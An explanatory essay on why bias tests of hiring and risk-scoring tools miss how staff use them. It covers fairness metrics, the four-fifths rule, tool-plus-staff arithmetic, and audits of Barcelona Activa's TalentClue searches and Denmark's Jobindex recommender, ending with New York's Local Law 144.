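# Why testing an AI system for bias in isolation misses how organisations use it

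## What a bias test of a model measures and what it leaves out

Employers, courts and public agencies use software tools to help decide whom to interview, whom to release before trial and whose benefit claim to inspect. A tool may be a statistical model, a scoring rule, a ranking system or a search platform. A vendor usually supplies it to a deployer, the organisation that uses it in making decisions about people. A bias test checks whether the tool treats groups of people, such as women and men, differently. The usual test is a component evaluation, in which the tester runs the tool on records of people from each group and compares the outputs or errors, without considering what staff later do with them. An end-to-end evaluation follows people through every step, automated and human, to the final decision. The two kinds of test can produce opposite results for the same tool.

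### Where the tool sits in a hiring process

In *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025) mapped how one recruitment firm fills a vacancy for a client. The client describes the job, and a recruiter turns that into a job description and a list of requirements, using an AI writing aid that flags biased language. The recruiter then looks for candidates on LinkedIn, on job sites and in the firm's own database, which is searched with a matching tool. The tool extracts features from each CV and from the vacancy, removes gendered wording, and scores how well the two fit, partly by closeness of meaning and partly by fixed rules. It then adjusts the score for the distance between candidate and employer and returns the top-ranked candidates. The recruiter checks this list, merges it with candidates from the other sources, phones some of them,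 interviews fewer, and sends a final list to the client, who chooses.

The researchers found no way for the matching tool to introduce gender bias, provided that gendered wording is successfully removed. The tool does not read employment dates, so a gap for parental leave cannot count against anyone. But the recruiter's and the client's own preferences could still introduce bias, and the firm's safeguards did not prevent this. The tool's one unresolved problem was the distance adjustment, which could disadvantage people from particular areas.

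The recruiters also misunderstood the tool. They thought of it as a search tool, while the developers thought of it as a ranking tool, and the recruiters did not know that it discards their job description whenever the client has supplied one. These findings come from three interviews, with two recruiters and a developer, and they identify where bias could enter without measuring whether it does. Still, they show that a gender test of the matching tool would cover only one step, for one of several sources of candidates.

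### What the tests compare

Testers can choose from several measures of bias, and a small invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and a tool shortlists 50 As and 35 Bs. Suppose we also know that 50 of the As and 25 of the Bs would do the job well. The tool shortlists 40 of the 50 capable As and 10 of the other As, and 20 of the 25 capable Bs and 15 of the other Bs.

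| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of a group that passes a given step | A: 50%; B: 35% |
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group | 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70 |
| Four-fifths benchmark | US rule of thumb: in hiring, an impact ratio below 0.80 deserves scrutiny | 0.70 is below 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates in every group | 50% against 35%: fails |
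| Error-rate parity | Equal rates of right and wrong selection among people with the same true outcome | Good candidates: 80% and 80%; others: 20% and 20%: holds |
| Calibration | People with the same output do well equally often, whatever their group | Of those on the shortlist, 80% of As and 57% of Bs do well: fails |

The tool passes the error-rate test and fails the others, and no programming mistake caused this. Carey and Wu (2022) define the three parity conditions formally in *The Fairness Field Guide*. Demographic parity requires the output to be statistically independent of the group. Error-rate parity requires the output to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome. Calibration requires the true outcome to be independent of the group among people with the same output.

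The conflict between the last two follows from a line of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group who would do the job well, *t* the share of those people who are shortlisted, and *f* the share of the rest of the group who are shortlisted. The proportion of shortlisted people who do well is then *tp* ÷ (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *t* and *f* are equal across groups but *p* differs, the proportions must differ too, as 80% and 57% do here. Both can hold only if *p* is equal across groups or prediction is perfect.

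The best-known dispute in the field arose from this algebra. It concerned COMPAS, a risk score for US courts that ranks defendants by their predicted chance of committing a new offence. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The vendor used a different measure and replied, also correctly, that the score was equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers found that it satisfied forms of calibration.

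Each of these measures can mislead even about the kind of fairness it is meant to test. Carey and Wu note that a tool can reach demographic parity by choosing carefully among As and at random among Bs. Error rates and calibration depend on a record of who was a good candidate or borrower, and that record may be wrong. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, give the example of US lenders who marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. A model that learns from those labels repeats the error, and a test against the same labels will count it as correct. Hiring records are also incomplete, because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed.

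### The four-fifths benchmark

The figure of 0.80 has more authority than its history supports. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official justification for the number, only an anecdotal account that some drafters wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and the group compromised on 80%. The drafters wanted a measure that officials could calculate without a statistical test, which few officials could then run. Federal agencies adopted the benchmark in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to sort them. The agencies' commentary described it as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition".

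A low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding of disparate impact, the US doctrine on practices that look neutral but burden one group more than another. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They also consider whether the employer's practice serves a business need and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the benchmark a crude test that flags too much in some cases and too little in others. For example, if an employer picks 5 of 10 people from group A and 3 of 10 from group B, the ratio is 0.60, which fails the benchmark even though a difference of two people could easily be chance. If a large employer picks 5,000 of 10,000 from group A and 4,100 of 10,000 from group B, the ratio of 0.82 passes, although chance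 is not a plausible explanation for a difference of 900 people.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If 98% of As and 90% of Bs pass a screen, the impact ratio for passing is 0.92, well above the benchmark. But 2% of As and 10% of Bs are rejected, so Bs are rejected five times as often. The choice of outcome matters outside hiring. Selection for a fraud inspection is a burden, so an impact ratio above 1 indicates disadvantage there.

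Watkins and Chen worry most about the benchmark's spread into software. Several packages that developers use to check models for bias have adopted the threshold, some under the name "disparate impact". The packages in their survey had at least 600,000 downloads in total by early 2022. One of these, Aequitas, extended the 0.8–1.25 band to measures such as false positive rates, though the 1978 guidelines offer no support for doing so. Microsoft's package, Fairlearn, suggests no threshold. A developer who sees a green "pass" may reasonably, but wrongly, take it for a legal clearance.

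The benchmark's official standing is in doubt. The EEOC is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*; these are most likely the 1978 guidelines. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, objects to the wider attack on disparate-impact law while AI screening is spreading. Comparing selection rates cannot show whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, considers the lasting question about any such device.

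### The framing trap and the category error

A more basic objection would remain even with a better threshold or a better choice of measure. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers on fair machine learning define their subject too narrowly. They name five traps that result from this. The framing trap concerns bias tests most directly. It is a "failure to model the entire system" in which someone intends to ensure fairness.

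They describe three ways of drawing the boundary, which they call frames. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher checks only how well a model's outputs match the labels in its data, and cannot define fairness. In the data frame, the researcher also examines the inputs and outputs themselves, including the group each person belongs to. All the parity measures in the table above belong to this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the staff, rules and institutions that turn an output into a decision, which together with the tool form a sociotechnical system. They argue that only this frame lets anyone assess whether people are treated fairly, because it is employment and criminal justice that can be fair or unfair.

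Their example is a pretrial risk score that predicts, for instance, whether a defendant will miss a hearing. A vendor might guarantee that if a court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity will be no more than a stated percentage. But the judge receives the score as a recommendation, which is only one input to her decision on release, bail or detention. If she follows it only some of the time, she has in effect moved the cut-offs, and the guarantee may no longer hold at the stated percentage. If she departs from it more readily for some kinds of defendant than for others, the guarantee may not hold at all.

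Testers also need to know what happens after a tool has run to choose which error rate to equalise across groups. Selbst and colleagues point out that in a résumé screen, a wrongly accepted candidate gives the employer an extra interview to do, while a wrongly rejected one gets no further consideration, so a tester might care most about wrongful rejections. In pretrial detention, a wrongly flagged defendant stays in jail, so false alarms are the more urgent error.

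They accept that nobody can model every person and institution around a tool, and that trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction. So they ask only that researchers include at least one social element along with the technical one, and state the limits of the fairness guarantee plainly.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, sees two ways to read the question of whether an algorithm is fair. If the question is about the algorithm's statistical properties, Narayanan argues, the answer has little bearing on what happens to people, and calling it "fairness" is effectively a category error. If the question is about the whole decision system, nobody can answer it by studying the algorithm. Selbst and colleagues had already called it a category error to apply fairness to technology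 apart from its social setting.

Selbst and colleagues, at least in the framing trap, keep fairness between groups as the aim and widen the system in which to look for it. Narayanan questions that aim because he thinks discrimination is itself too narrow a lens. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, one could still argue that the state should not jail people for crimes they have yet to commit, or that defendants could not understand and contest their scores. In hiring, he reports, vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, yet to his knowledge none has allowed an independent audit of whether the product predicts job performance. Reporters who tested one video-interview tool got a much higher score for the same video after adding a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could satisfy every parity measure and still be useless for choosing candidates.

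He also denies that scholars can settle how much disparity is acceptable. Amazon said it chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016 based on cost and efficiency, but Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in the delivery area. He thinks democratic politics should decide how far a company must make up for the history behind such a disparity. He proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies" instead of fair algorithms. These are public or private organisations in which senior people set policy, software carries out part of it, and front-line staff with some discretion handle the cases.

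The two papers are closer than Narayanan's title suggests. The other four traps in Selbst and colleagues cover the contested meaning of fairness and the option of not building the tool, two subjects that make up much of his argument. He sees bias measures as diagnostics that can alert someone to a discriminatory decision process, but thinks they should not become constraints for a model to satisfy. He also credits public scrutiny of bias with some repairs, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that showed gender bias. "Category error" therefore seems too strong if it means that a component's test result is irrelevant to fairness. Its relevance depends on what staff do with the output, and that dependence can be quantified.

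### The arithmetic of tool and staff

Write *s* for an output of the tool, such as "recommended" or "not recommended". For any group, the probability of a favourable decision is then

P(decision | group) = Σ over *s* of P(decision | *s*, group) × P(*s* | group).

This is the law of total probability, and it holds for every process in which each person receives one output. The last factor, P(*s* | group), is how often the tool gives each output to members of the group. The factor before it is how often staff give the favourable decision to a person from that group with that output. A component evaluation measures only the last factor. Error-rate tests also leave out the staff factor, because they compare outputs among people with the same true outcome.

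Two invented examples show what the omission can do. Each has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example (a)** | | | |
| Tool recommends | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Staff accept | 80%: 240 | 60%: 180 | |
| Staff add from the rest | 10% of 700: 70 | 5% of 700: 35 | |
| Final selection | 310 | 215 | 0.69 |
| **Example (b)** | | | |
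| Tool recommends | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Staff accept | 70%: 210 | 90%: 180 | |
| Staff add from the rest | 5% of 700: 35 | 8% of 800: 64 | |
| Final selection | 245 | 244 | 1.00 |

In example (a), the tool's impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for the whole process is well below the benchmark. Staff decisions account for the entire gap of 95 people. Of these, 60 arise because staff accept fewer of the Bs the tool recommends, and 35 because they accept fewer of the Bs it doesn't recommend. A vendor could publish the tool's ratio in good faith even though an applicant from group B has only about two-thirds of a group A applicant's chance of being accepted.

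In example (b) the tool fails and the final numbers are level, but that doesn't establish that the process is fair. The staff's corrections offset the tool's gap in total, but the Bs they add may not be the Bs whom the tool wrongly passed over. The balance also depends on the habits of particular people. If the deployer later removes the staff and acts on the recommendations directly, the ratio drops to 0.67. A component test would have alerted the deployer to this risk beforehand.

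A variation on (b) shows when a component result does carry over to decisions. Suppose staff accept 70% of the people the tool recommends and add 5% of the rest, regardless of group. They select 245 As and 180 Bs, a ratio of 0.73, so the tool's disparity shrinks but remains. If the tool had given each output to both groups at the same rate, the selection rates would also have been equal. A component test that finds no such difference therefore supports a conclusion about decisions if staff respond alike to As and Bs with the same output. No test of the tool can check whether they do.

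The identity does not explain why the staff factor differs. Staff in example (a) might be prejudiced, might be applying an office rule that happens to fall harder on Bs, or might be using something they learned in an interview that the tool never had. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence beyond the formula. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, conclude from a review of 310 articles that a system's results depend on how its technical and social parts influence each other, an idea the formula makes precise.

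Most processes have more than one step. The overall impact ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, because a group's overall selection rate is the product of its pass rates among the people who reach each step. If each of three steps passes 50% of the As and 45% of the Bs who reach it, every step has a ratio of 0.90 and comfortably clears the benchmark. But the overall ratio is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73, since 125 of every 1,000 As get through all three steps, compared with about 91 of every 1,000 Bs.

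Real processes are often longer than that. The recruitment firm's candidates face the matching tool, the recruiter's check, a telephone call, an interview and the client's choice. An audit of Barcelona's public employment service covered seven stages. A later step can also offset a group's earlier disadvantage, since a ratio of 1.25 cancels an earlier one of 0.80. Multiplying ratios works only for steps in sequence. Where candidates arrive by parallel routes, such as LinkedIn and the database, an evaluator has to add up the numbers from each route first.

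### How staff change a tool's effect

Staff can alter the result before the tool runs by choosing its inputs. A recruiter writes the job description or search terms, and a caseworker decides what to enter in a form. These choices change the tool's own factor in the identity, so the deployer may get different outputs from those the vendor measured on test data.

Staff may follow a tool's recommendation, override it by deciding against it, or ignore it. Following it is sometimes sensible and sometimes a symptom of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or other evidence should count against it. Staff may override recommendations more often for one group than for another. If they ignore the recommendation and decide as they would have done without it, even a badly biased tool has little effect. Office rules that individual staff do not control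 also affect decisions. An office may cap the number of interviews, require a manager to approve each override, or always send a certain category of case to inspection.

Vendors and deployers often say a tool has a human in the loop when a person reviews its output before a decision takes effect. The term applies whether the reviewer follows every recommendation, corrects the tool's errors or introduces new ones.

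An evaluator can't tell how staff will respond to a tool from records that predate it. Selbst and colleagues warn that a new tool changes how the people around it behave. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and their first reactions may not last once scores become routine. The researchers suggest pilot studies, which would let a court find out before full deployment whether its judges follow the recommendations.

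## Barcelona's public employment service: an audit of seven stages

Records from a tool in daily use can show how staff used it. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, has these records for a service that finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women and men fared about equally in the overall hiring figures, but she found large gaps when she split the entries by salary, hours and age. She concludes that the system would have passed an audit of the model's output. The records are stronger evidence for the gaps than for that conclusion, because nobody tested TalentClue on its own.

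### Who decides, and what nobody records

| Stage | Who decides | What nobody records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer submits a vacancy | Employer sets the requirements, hours and salary | Whether the requirements could exclude a group unfairly |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Agency; one analyst then handles the vacancy | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3. Analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | The search terms |
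| 4. Analyst searches TalentClue | Analyst sets the filters; platform matches and ranks | Which filters the analyst used |
| 5. Platform returns profiles | Platform | Who was left out |
| 6. Analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for choosing or rejecting anyone |
| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Employer | Most results after the shortlist |

The analyst has a lot of discretion in searching for candidates. Suppose a restaurant wants an experienced waiter. The analyst has to choose search terms, and Spanish has both a masculine word for the job, *camarero*, and a feminine one, *camarera*. A search for the masculine word might miss women who used the feminine one in their profiles, depending on how the platform matches text. The analyst can then use TalentClue's filters to narrow the results by education, experience or location, and also by sex or age. If an analyst excluded everyone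 over 50, nobody could find out later from the agency's records.

The agency had no documented procedure for checking vacancies when Galdón-Clavell mapped the process. It may have one now, since according to Barcelona Activa's *The Talent Management service promotes connections between companies and professionals in Barcelona* (2025), the agency validates each vacancy and makes sure job offers comply with regulations. Such a procedure would help at stage 1, but the search and the shortlist would still be undocumented.

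### The overall hiring figures

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hired candidates, so men made up 48.5% and 50.2%. Dividing each sex's share of hires by its share of registrations gives its relative success, and the impact ratio follows:

(49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) = 0.967 ÷ 1.035 ≈ 0.93.

This is well above the four-fifths benchmark. Galdón-Clavell reports that the difference between 51.5% and 49.8% is not statistically significant, but that does not establish equal outcomes. A difference of 1.7 percentage points would normally be significant with about 3,300 hires, so fewer hires were probably recorded. With 2,500 hires, for example, the data would be compatible with any ratio from about 0.86 to 1.01.

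The record of hires is incomplete because the agency does not systematically collect results from employers. The figure of 49.8% therefore covers only the hires that somebody entered in the system. Barcelona Activa counted 973 hirings through the service in 2024. If employers report some kinds of hire more often than others, the share of women among recorded hires could differ from their share among all hires.

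### Gaps by salary, hours and sector

The picture changes at the shortlisting stage. These are the percentages of women's and men's entries that ended in a place on a shortlist, by the kind of vacancy:

| Vacancy | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
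| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in the part-time and lowest-paid vacancies and worse in the rest. The ratios for full-time and mid-salary vacancies fall below the benchmark. Galdón-Clavell's significance tests treat every entry as independent, although one person can account for many entries, so they somewhat overstate the certainty. Gaps of this size in groups this large would probably remain significant after a correction.

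An average over all vacancies can hide such gaps if women and men are considered for different jobs. If men's and women's entries both divide equally between full-time and part-time jobs, the shortlisting rates in the table give an overall ratio of 0.89. If 80% of women's entries are for part-time jobs and men's are still divided equally, the ratio rises to 0.97, even though a woman's chance of being shortlisted for a full-time job has not changed.

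The salary results cover only part of the data. Analysts shortlisted men at a rate of 11.89% overall but below 9.5% in each of the three salary bands. An overall rate cannot be higher than the rate in every group it combines, so many entries must fall outside the bands, perhaps because the vacancy gave no salary. The ratio of 0.786 therefore does not cover those entries.

Galdón-Clavell also compared women's share of the candidates matched to vacancies with their share of the shortlists, sector by sector. In real estate and architecture, women's share dropped from 27.0% to 14.6%. That implies an impact ratio of about 0.46, much lower than any she highlights for women. Their share also fell significantly in industry and metallurgy, energy, and logistics and trading. In healthcare it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, which implies a ratio of about 0.78 for men relative to women. Men's disadvantage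 there was roughly the same as women's in mid-salary vacancies, but it gets much less attention in the audit. The other 15 sectors showed no significant change.

The sector comparison comes closest to isolating what analysts did, because it starts with people the search had already matched. But the platform may still have influenced the result. An analyst who reads from the top of a list and stops after 20 profiles is relying on the platform's ranking, and nobody recorded the order in which profiles appeared.

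Women were matched to lower-paid vacancies than men before shortlisting began. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for vacancies matched to women, 6.5% less than the €17,639 for men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12. Galdón-Clavell rightly infers that women's concentration in lower-paying sectors cannot explain the whole gap. But comparing pay within sectors is only a coarse control, because an architect and a receptionist in an architect's office work in the same sector, and the records contain no skills, qualifications or work experience to distinguish them.

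Oddly, candidates with degrees or higher vocational training were 40–42% less likely to reach a shortlist than high-school graduates. Many of the vacancies may have been entry-level jobs whose employers did not want people with higher qualifications. Women make up 58–62% of the entries in several higher-education categories but only 37% of those with a secondary certificate. A preference for less educated candidates would therefore lower women's overall shortlisting rate even if analysts never considered sex. Such a preference could still be unfair to women, but it would need a different remedy than direct discrimination by sex would.

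Galdón-Clavell too quickly rules out candidates' preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap. She argues that analysts match candidates to vacancies, so candidates do not choose. But her salary chart refers to the "role applied to", and she suggests that shortlisting rates fell because applications increased. If candidates apply for at least some vacancies, their choices may affect who competes for full-time work.

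### Age, gender identity and country of origin

The gender gap is largest among candidates aged 46 to 55. Analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men's entries in that group and 10.4% of the women's, a ratio Galdón-Clavell gives as 0.77 (the rounded rates give 0.78). She calls this a compounded disadvantage and says the gap widens with age. Women trail men in every age group, but the ratios from youngest to oldest are 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, so the gap narrows between the second and third groups.

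"Compounded" is also doubtful because it suggests that being older and being a woman each counted against a candidate. In fact, the 46–55 group had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. The ratio is low because men of that age did especially well.

Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the process, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. If the absence is real, it is the most serious finding in the audit. Galdón-Clavell allows for three explanations: older people may never have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. A complete absence fits the last explanation, or a fixed rule at registration, better than it fits discrimination by analysts. Many analysts working on thousands of vacancies would be unlikely to exclude every older candidate, and any they passed over should still appear as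 registered. The top age band, 46–55, also overlaps with the supposedly missing group at age 55.

Figures from another of the agency's services do not settle the matter. Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona Activa atén més de 100 persones al dia* (2021) reports that 39% of people who used the agency's job-guidance points were aged 25 to 39 and 41% were aged 40 to 54. The remaining 20% were younger or older, but the council did not say how many were in each group. The simplest check would be to ask the agency whether the original database contains anyone over 55.

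The audit has only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, a category that also includes people who answered "other". Analysts shortlisted 10 of these entries (3.51%). At the men's rate of 11.89%, they would have shortlisted about 34. If the entries are independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the 285 entries could come from a few dozen people, in which case one person with an unusual profile could shift the result. Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative.

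She also reports that none of the 285 was forwarded to an employer, but this adds almost no evidence. The forwarding rate for Spanish candidates was 0.518%. At that rate, one would expect about 1.5 of the 285 to be forwarded, and zero would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The forwarding records are also puzzling, because the shortlist is supposed to go to the employer, yet among Spanish candidates only one entry was forwarded for every 20 shortlisted.

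The gaps by country of origin are wider than most of those by gender. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of entries from Spanish candidates, 5.80% from other EU citizens and 6.48% from people from outside the EU, giving ratios of 0.565 and 0.631 relative to Spanish candidates. The audit could not account for language skills or foreign qualifications that employers might not recognise, so Galdón-Clavell treats these results as indicative too.

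Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. She gives the size of the non-EU group as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077%, but one forwarded entry out of 242 would be 0.41%. She says that 24% of records lack gender, yet reports more than 240,000 entries each for women and men, which leaves at most 17,000 of the 497,000 without it. She also reports that the youngest candidates had the highest discard rate of any age group, at about 13%, but that the rates for all men and all women were above 35%. There may be a simple explanation, such as mixing counts of people with counts of entries. Until someone explains the discrepancies, the results for small groups deserve particular caution.

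### How the gender gap changed

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Galdón-Clavell notes that the smaller gap may therefore reflect tighter competition rather than fairer treatment.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the falling average from the change in women's relative chances. If women and men had similar numbers of entries, a gap of 6.5 points around an average of 18% means rates of about 14.8% for women and 21.3% for men, an impact ratio of 0.69. The same calculation for 2022 gives about 8.4% and 9.7%, a ratio of 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69 while the average fell to 9%, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 points. So the falling average accounts for more than half of the narrowing, but women's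 relative chances also improved.

Nobody knows why the results improved. The agency documented no deliberate change, but candidates, vacancies, analysts and the platform could all have changed over five years. An auditor would have found a serious gender gap in shortlisting in 2017 but a modest one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell uses this to argue for continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits.

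### What the vendor did not disclose

TalentClue's vendor treats its matching and ranking methods as proprietary. Neither Barcelona Activa nor the audit team was told how the platform matches text, how much weight it gives each signal, or whether the vendor had ever tested it for bias. On its product page, the vendor promises an "intelligent database, always accessible and easy to search", but does not explain how a search orders the candidates.

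This matters because different causes need different fixes. Suppose the agency noticed that searches for *camarero* returned few women. If the platform matches exact words, analysts could solve the problem by also searching for *camarera*. If it ranks candidates with a model trained on past hiring, an extra search term might achieve nothing, and the agency would need the vendor to change the model. The agency could not tell which was the case. It also couldn't calculate how often the platform returned eligible women compared with eligible men, because it had no record of the people each search left out.

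The vendor is only partly responsible for that ignorance. Barcelona Activa could have logged its own search terms, filters and reasons for rejection without anyone's permission. Those records would have shown whether analysts were filtering by sex or age, though not how the ranking worked.

A closed system can still be tested from outside. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) tested China's four largest job boards without access to their code. They created pairs of profiles that were identical except for the declared gender and a matching name, and recorded the jobs that each board recommended. The recommendations differed even before the profiles had been used to view or apply for any jobs, which showed that the boards were using gender. The differences were small, with 87.6% of the advertisements the same and jobs recommended to women paying 0.2% less. The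 much larger pay gap in Barcelona does not mean that TalentClue is more biased, because the women and men in its database differ in many ways besides gender.

A tester with access to TalentClue could have added pairs of similar profiles and run the same searches on both. But a proper test would have needed realistic searches, based on how staff used the platform, and nobody had kept a record of those searches.

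Other companies have been more open. InfoJobs, a large Spanish recruitment company, worked with FINDHR, the EU research project on discrimination in hiring software that the audit was part of. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025), by the feminist network WIDE+, describes how InfoJobs built a dashboard to monitor discrimination across job categories and tried out changes to the algorithm that ranks candidates. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to a vendor's documentation and test results a condition of purchase, while they still have some bargaining power.

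### Would a test of the platform have passed it?

Galdón-Clavell contrasts her findings with those of a hypothetical "model-output audit". She says such an audit would compare women's share of registered candidates with their share of hires, find no significant difference and conclude that the system does not discriminate. She has in mind the bias audits that New York City requires.

But the comparison she describes covers the whole hiring process, so it is not a component evaluation. A candidate counts as hired only after an analyst has shortlisted her and an employer has chosen her, so the ratio of 0.93 reflects every human decision in the process. A component evaluation would test whether TalentClue returned women and men at similar rates, or ranked them similarly, in the same searches. It might have found no disparity, or a worse one than any in the audit. Even a brief inspection would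 have revealed the filters for sex and age. The claim that the system would have passed a test of the model alone is therefore a fairly weak inference.

Her comparison also changes both the vacancies and the stages being measured. The reassuring figure covers all vacancies from registration to hiring, while most of the troubling figures cover selected vacancies and stop at the shortlist. Some of the contrast comes from looking at an earlier stage. In 2017 the shortlisting ratio for women overall was about 0.69, which fails the benchmark even before vacancies are split by salary or hours.

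Component evaluations can also split the data. In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues studied a recommendation system developed with France's public employment service. They compared the wages and contract types of the jobs it recommended to women and men, both with and without taking account of job seekers' qualifications and search criteria. This was a component evaluation, and it addressed much the same question as the audit's comparison of salaries in Barcelona. But no test of TalentClue's output could have measured the shortlisting gaps, however finely the tester divided the data, because analysts draw up the shortlists.

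The audit shows that an overall figure can be satisfactory even when there are large gaps for particular jobs, and that following candidates through the stages helps to locate those gaps. It cannot show how much of any gap came from the platform because, as Galdón-Clavell says, the records do not allow her to separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Without data on candidates' qualifications and experience, she also cannot compare women and men who were equally suited to a vacancy, so the 24% gap in full-time shortlisting is a good reason to investigate but does not measure discrimination.

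She also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Mozilla describes her as the founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, a venture-backed firm whose software automates impact analysis and monitoring. The audit recommends continuous monitoring, with possible support from independent providers. FINDHR funded the audit, and the EU research database CORDIS lists Eticas among the project's partners.

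The firm also keeps some of its own methods private. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) publish the thresholds they use to grade one privacy risk but withhold most of the others. They grade each risk by the worst result among its checks because an average can hide a serious failure. This helps to find problems, and it may help explain why the Barcelona audit focuses on the lowest ratios for women and includes little about men in healthcare. These choices don't make the impact ratios wrong, and anyone can check the ratios by dividing the published selection rates.

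### A Danish job portal with more complete records

Better records let researchers separate the tool's effects from the staff's. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses logs from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable candidates about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can examine or skip. The logs cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and record whom the system recommended and whom the recruiter viewed, clicked on and contacted.

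To measure the tool alone, the researchers imagined that Jobindex had automatically contacted the same number of top-ranked candidates for each vacancy as the recruiter did. The impact ratio for women was then 0.699. Among the people recruiters actually contacted, it was 0.813 when they skipped the list and searched for themselves, and 0.854 when they examined the list and then searched.

In the logs, that last figure splits into a ratio of 0.791 among candidates whom recruiters contacted from the recommended list and 0.876 among those they found afterwards in their own searches. So recruiters reduced the list's disparity when they chose from it, and reduced it again by adding other people, even though Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in the search results.

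A component evaluation of this recommender would have found a ratio well below the benchmark, although the ratio for the whole process was above it. Galdón-Clavell supposes the reverse about Barcelona, but here the researchers measured both ratios. Someone who tested only the recommender would have had good reason to demand improvements, but would have overestimated the disparity in whom recruiters contacted.

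The comparison between recruiters with and without the tool is less reliable. Recruiters decided when to examine the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two sets of vacancies differ. The tool's ratio was slightly higher, at 0.710, for the vacancies where they examined the list. Jobindex also does not know who was hired, and the ratios compare women and men across all available CVs, whether or not they were qualified for the job. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations first may have improved recruiters' later searches, but confirming this would require a trial that assigned vacancies at random.

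Like the Barcelona results, Kaya and Bogers's results changed over time. The ratio for the top-ranked recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month, although Jobindex never retrained the model during the study. They think the mix of women and men in the CV database may have changed. A vendor's test result can therefore go out of date even if the vendor hasn't changed the tool.

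## Hiring rules in New York, the UK and the EU: what must be checked

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. An employer needs an audit only if its staff give the tool enough weight, but the auditor does not have to measure how staff use it. The UK's data protection regulator has looked into how employers' staff use such tools, and from December 2027 EU law will require employers to assign trained people to oversee them.

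### Which tools New York's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

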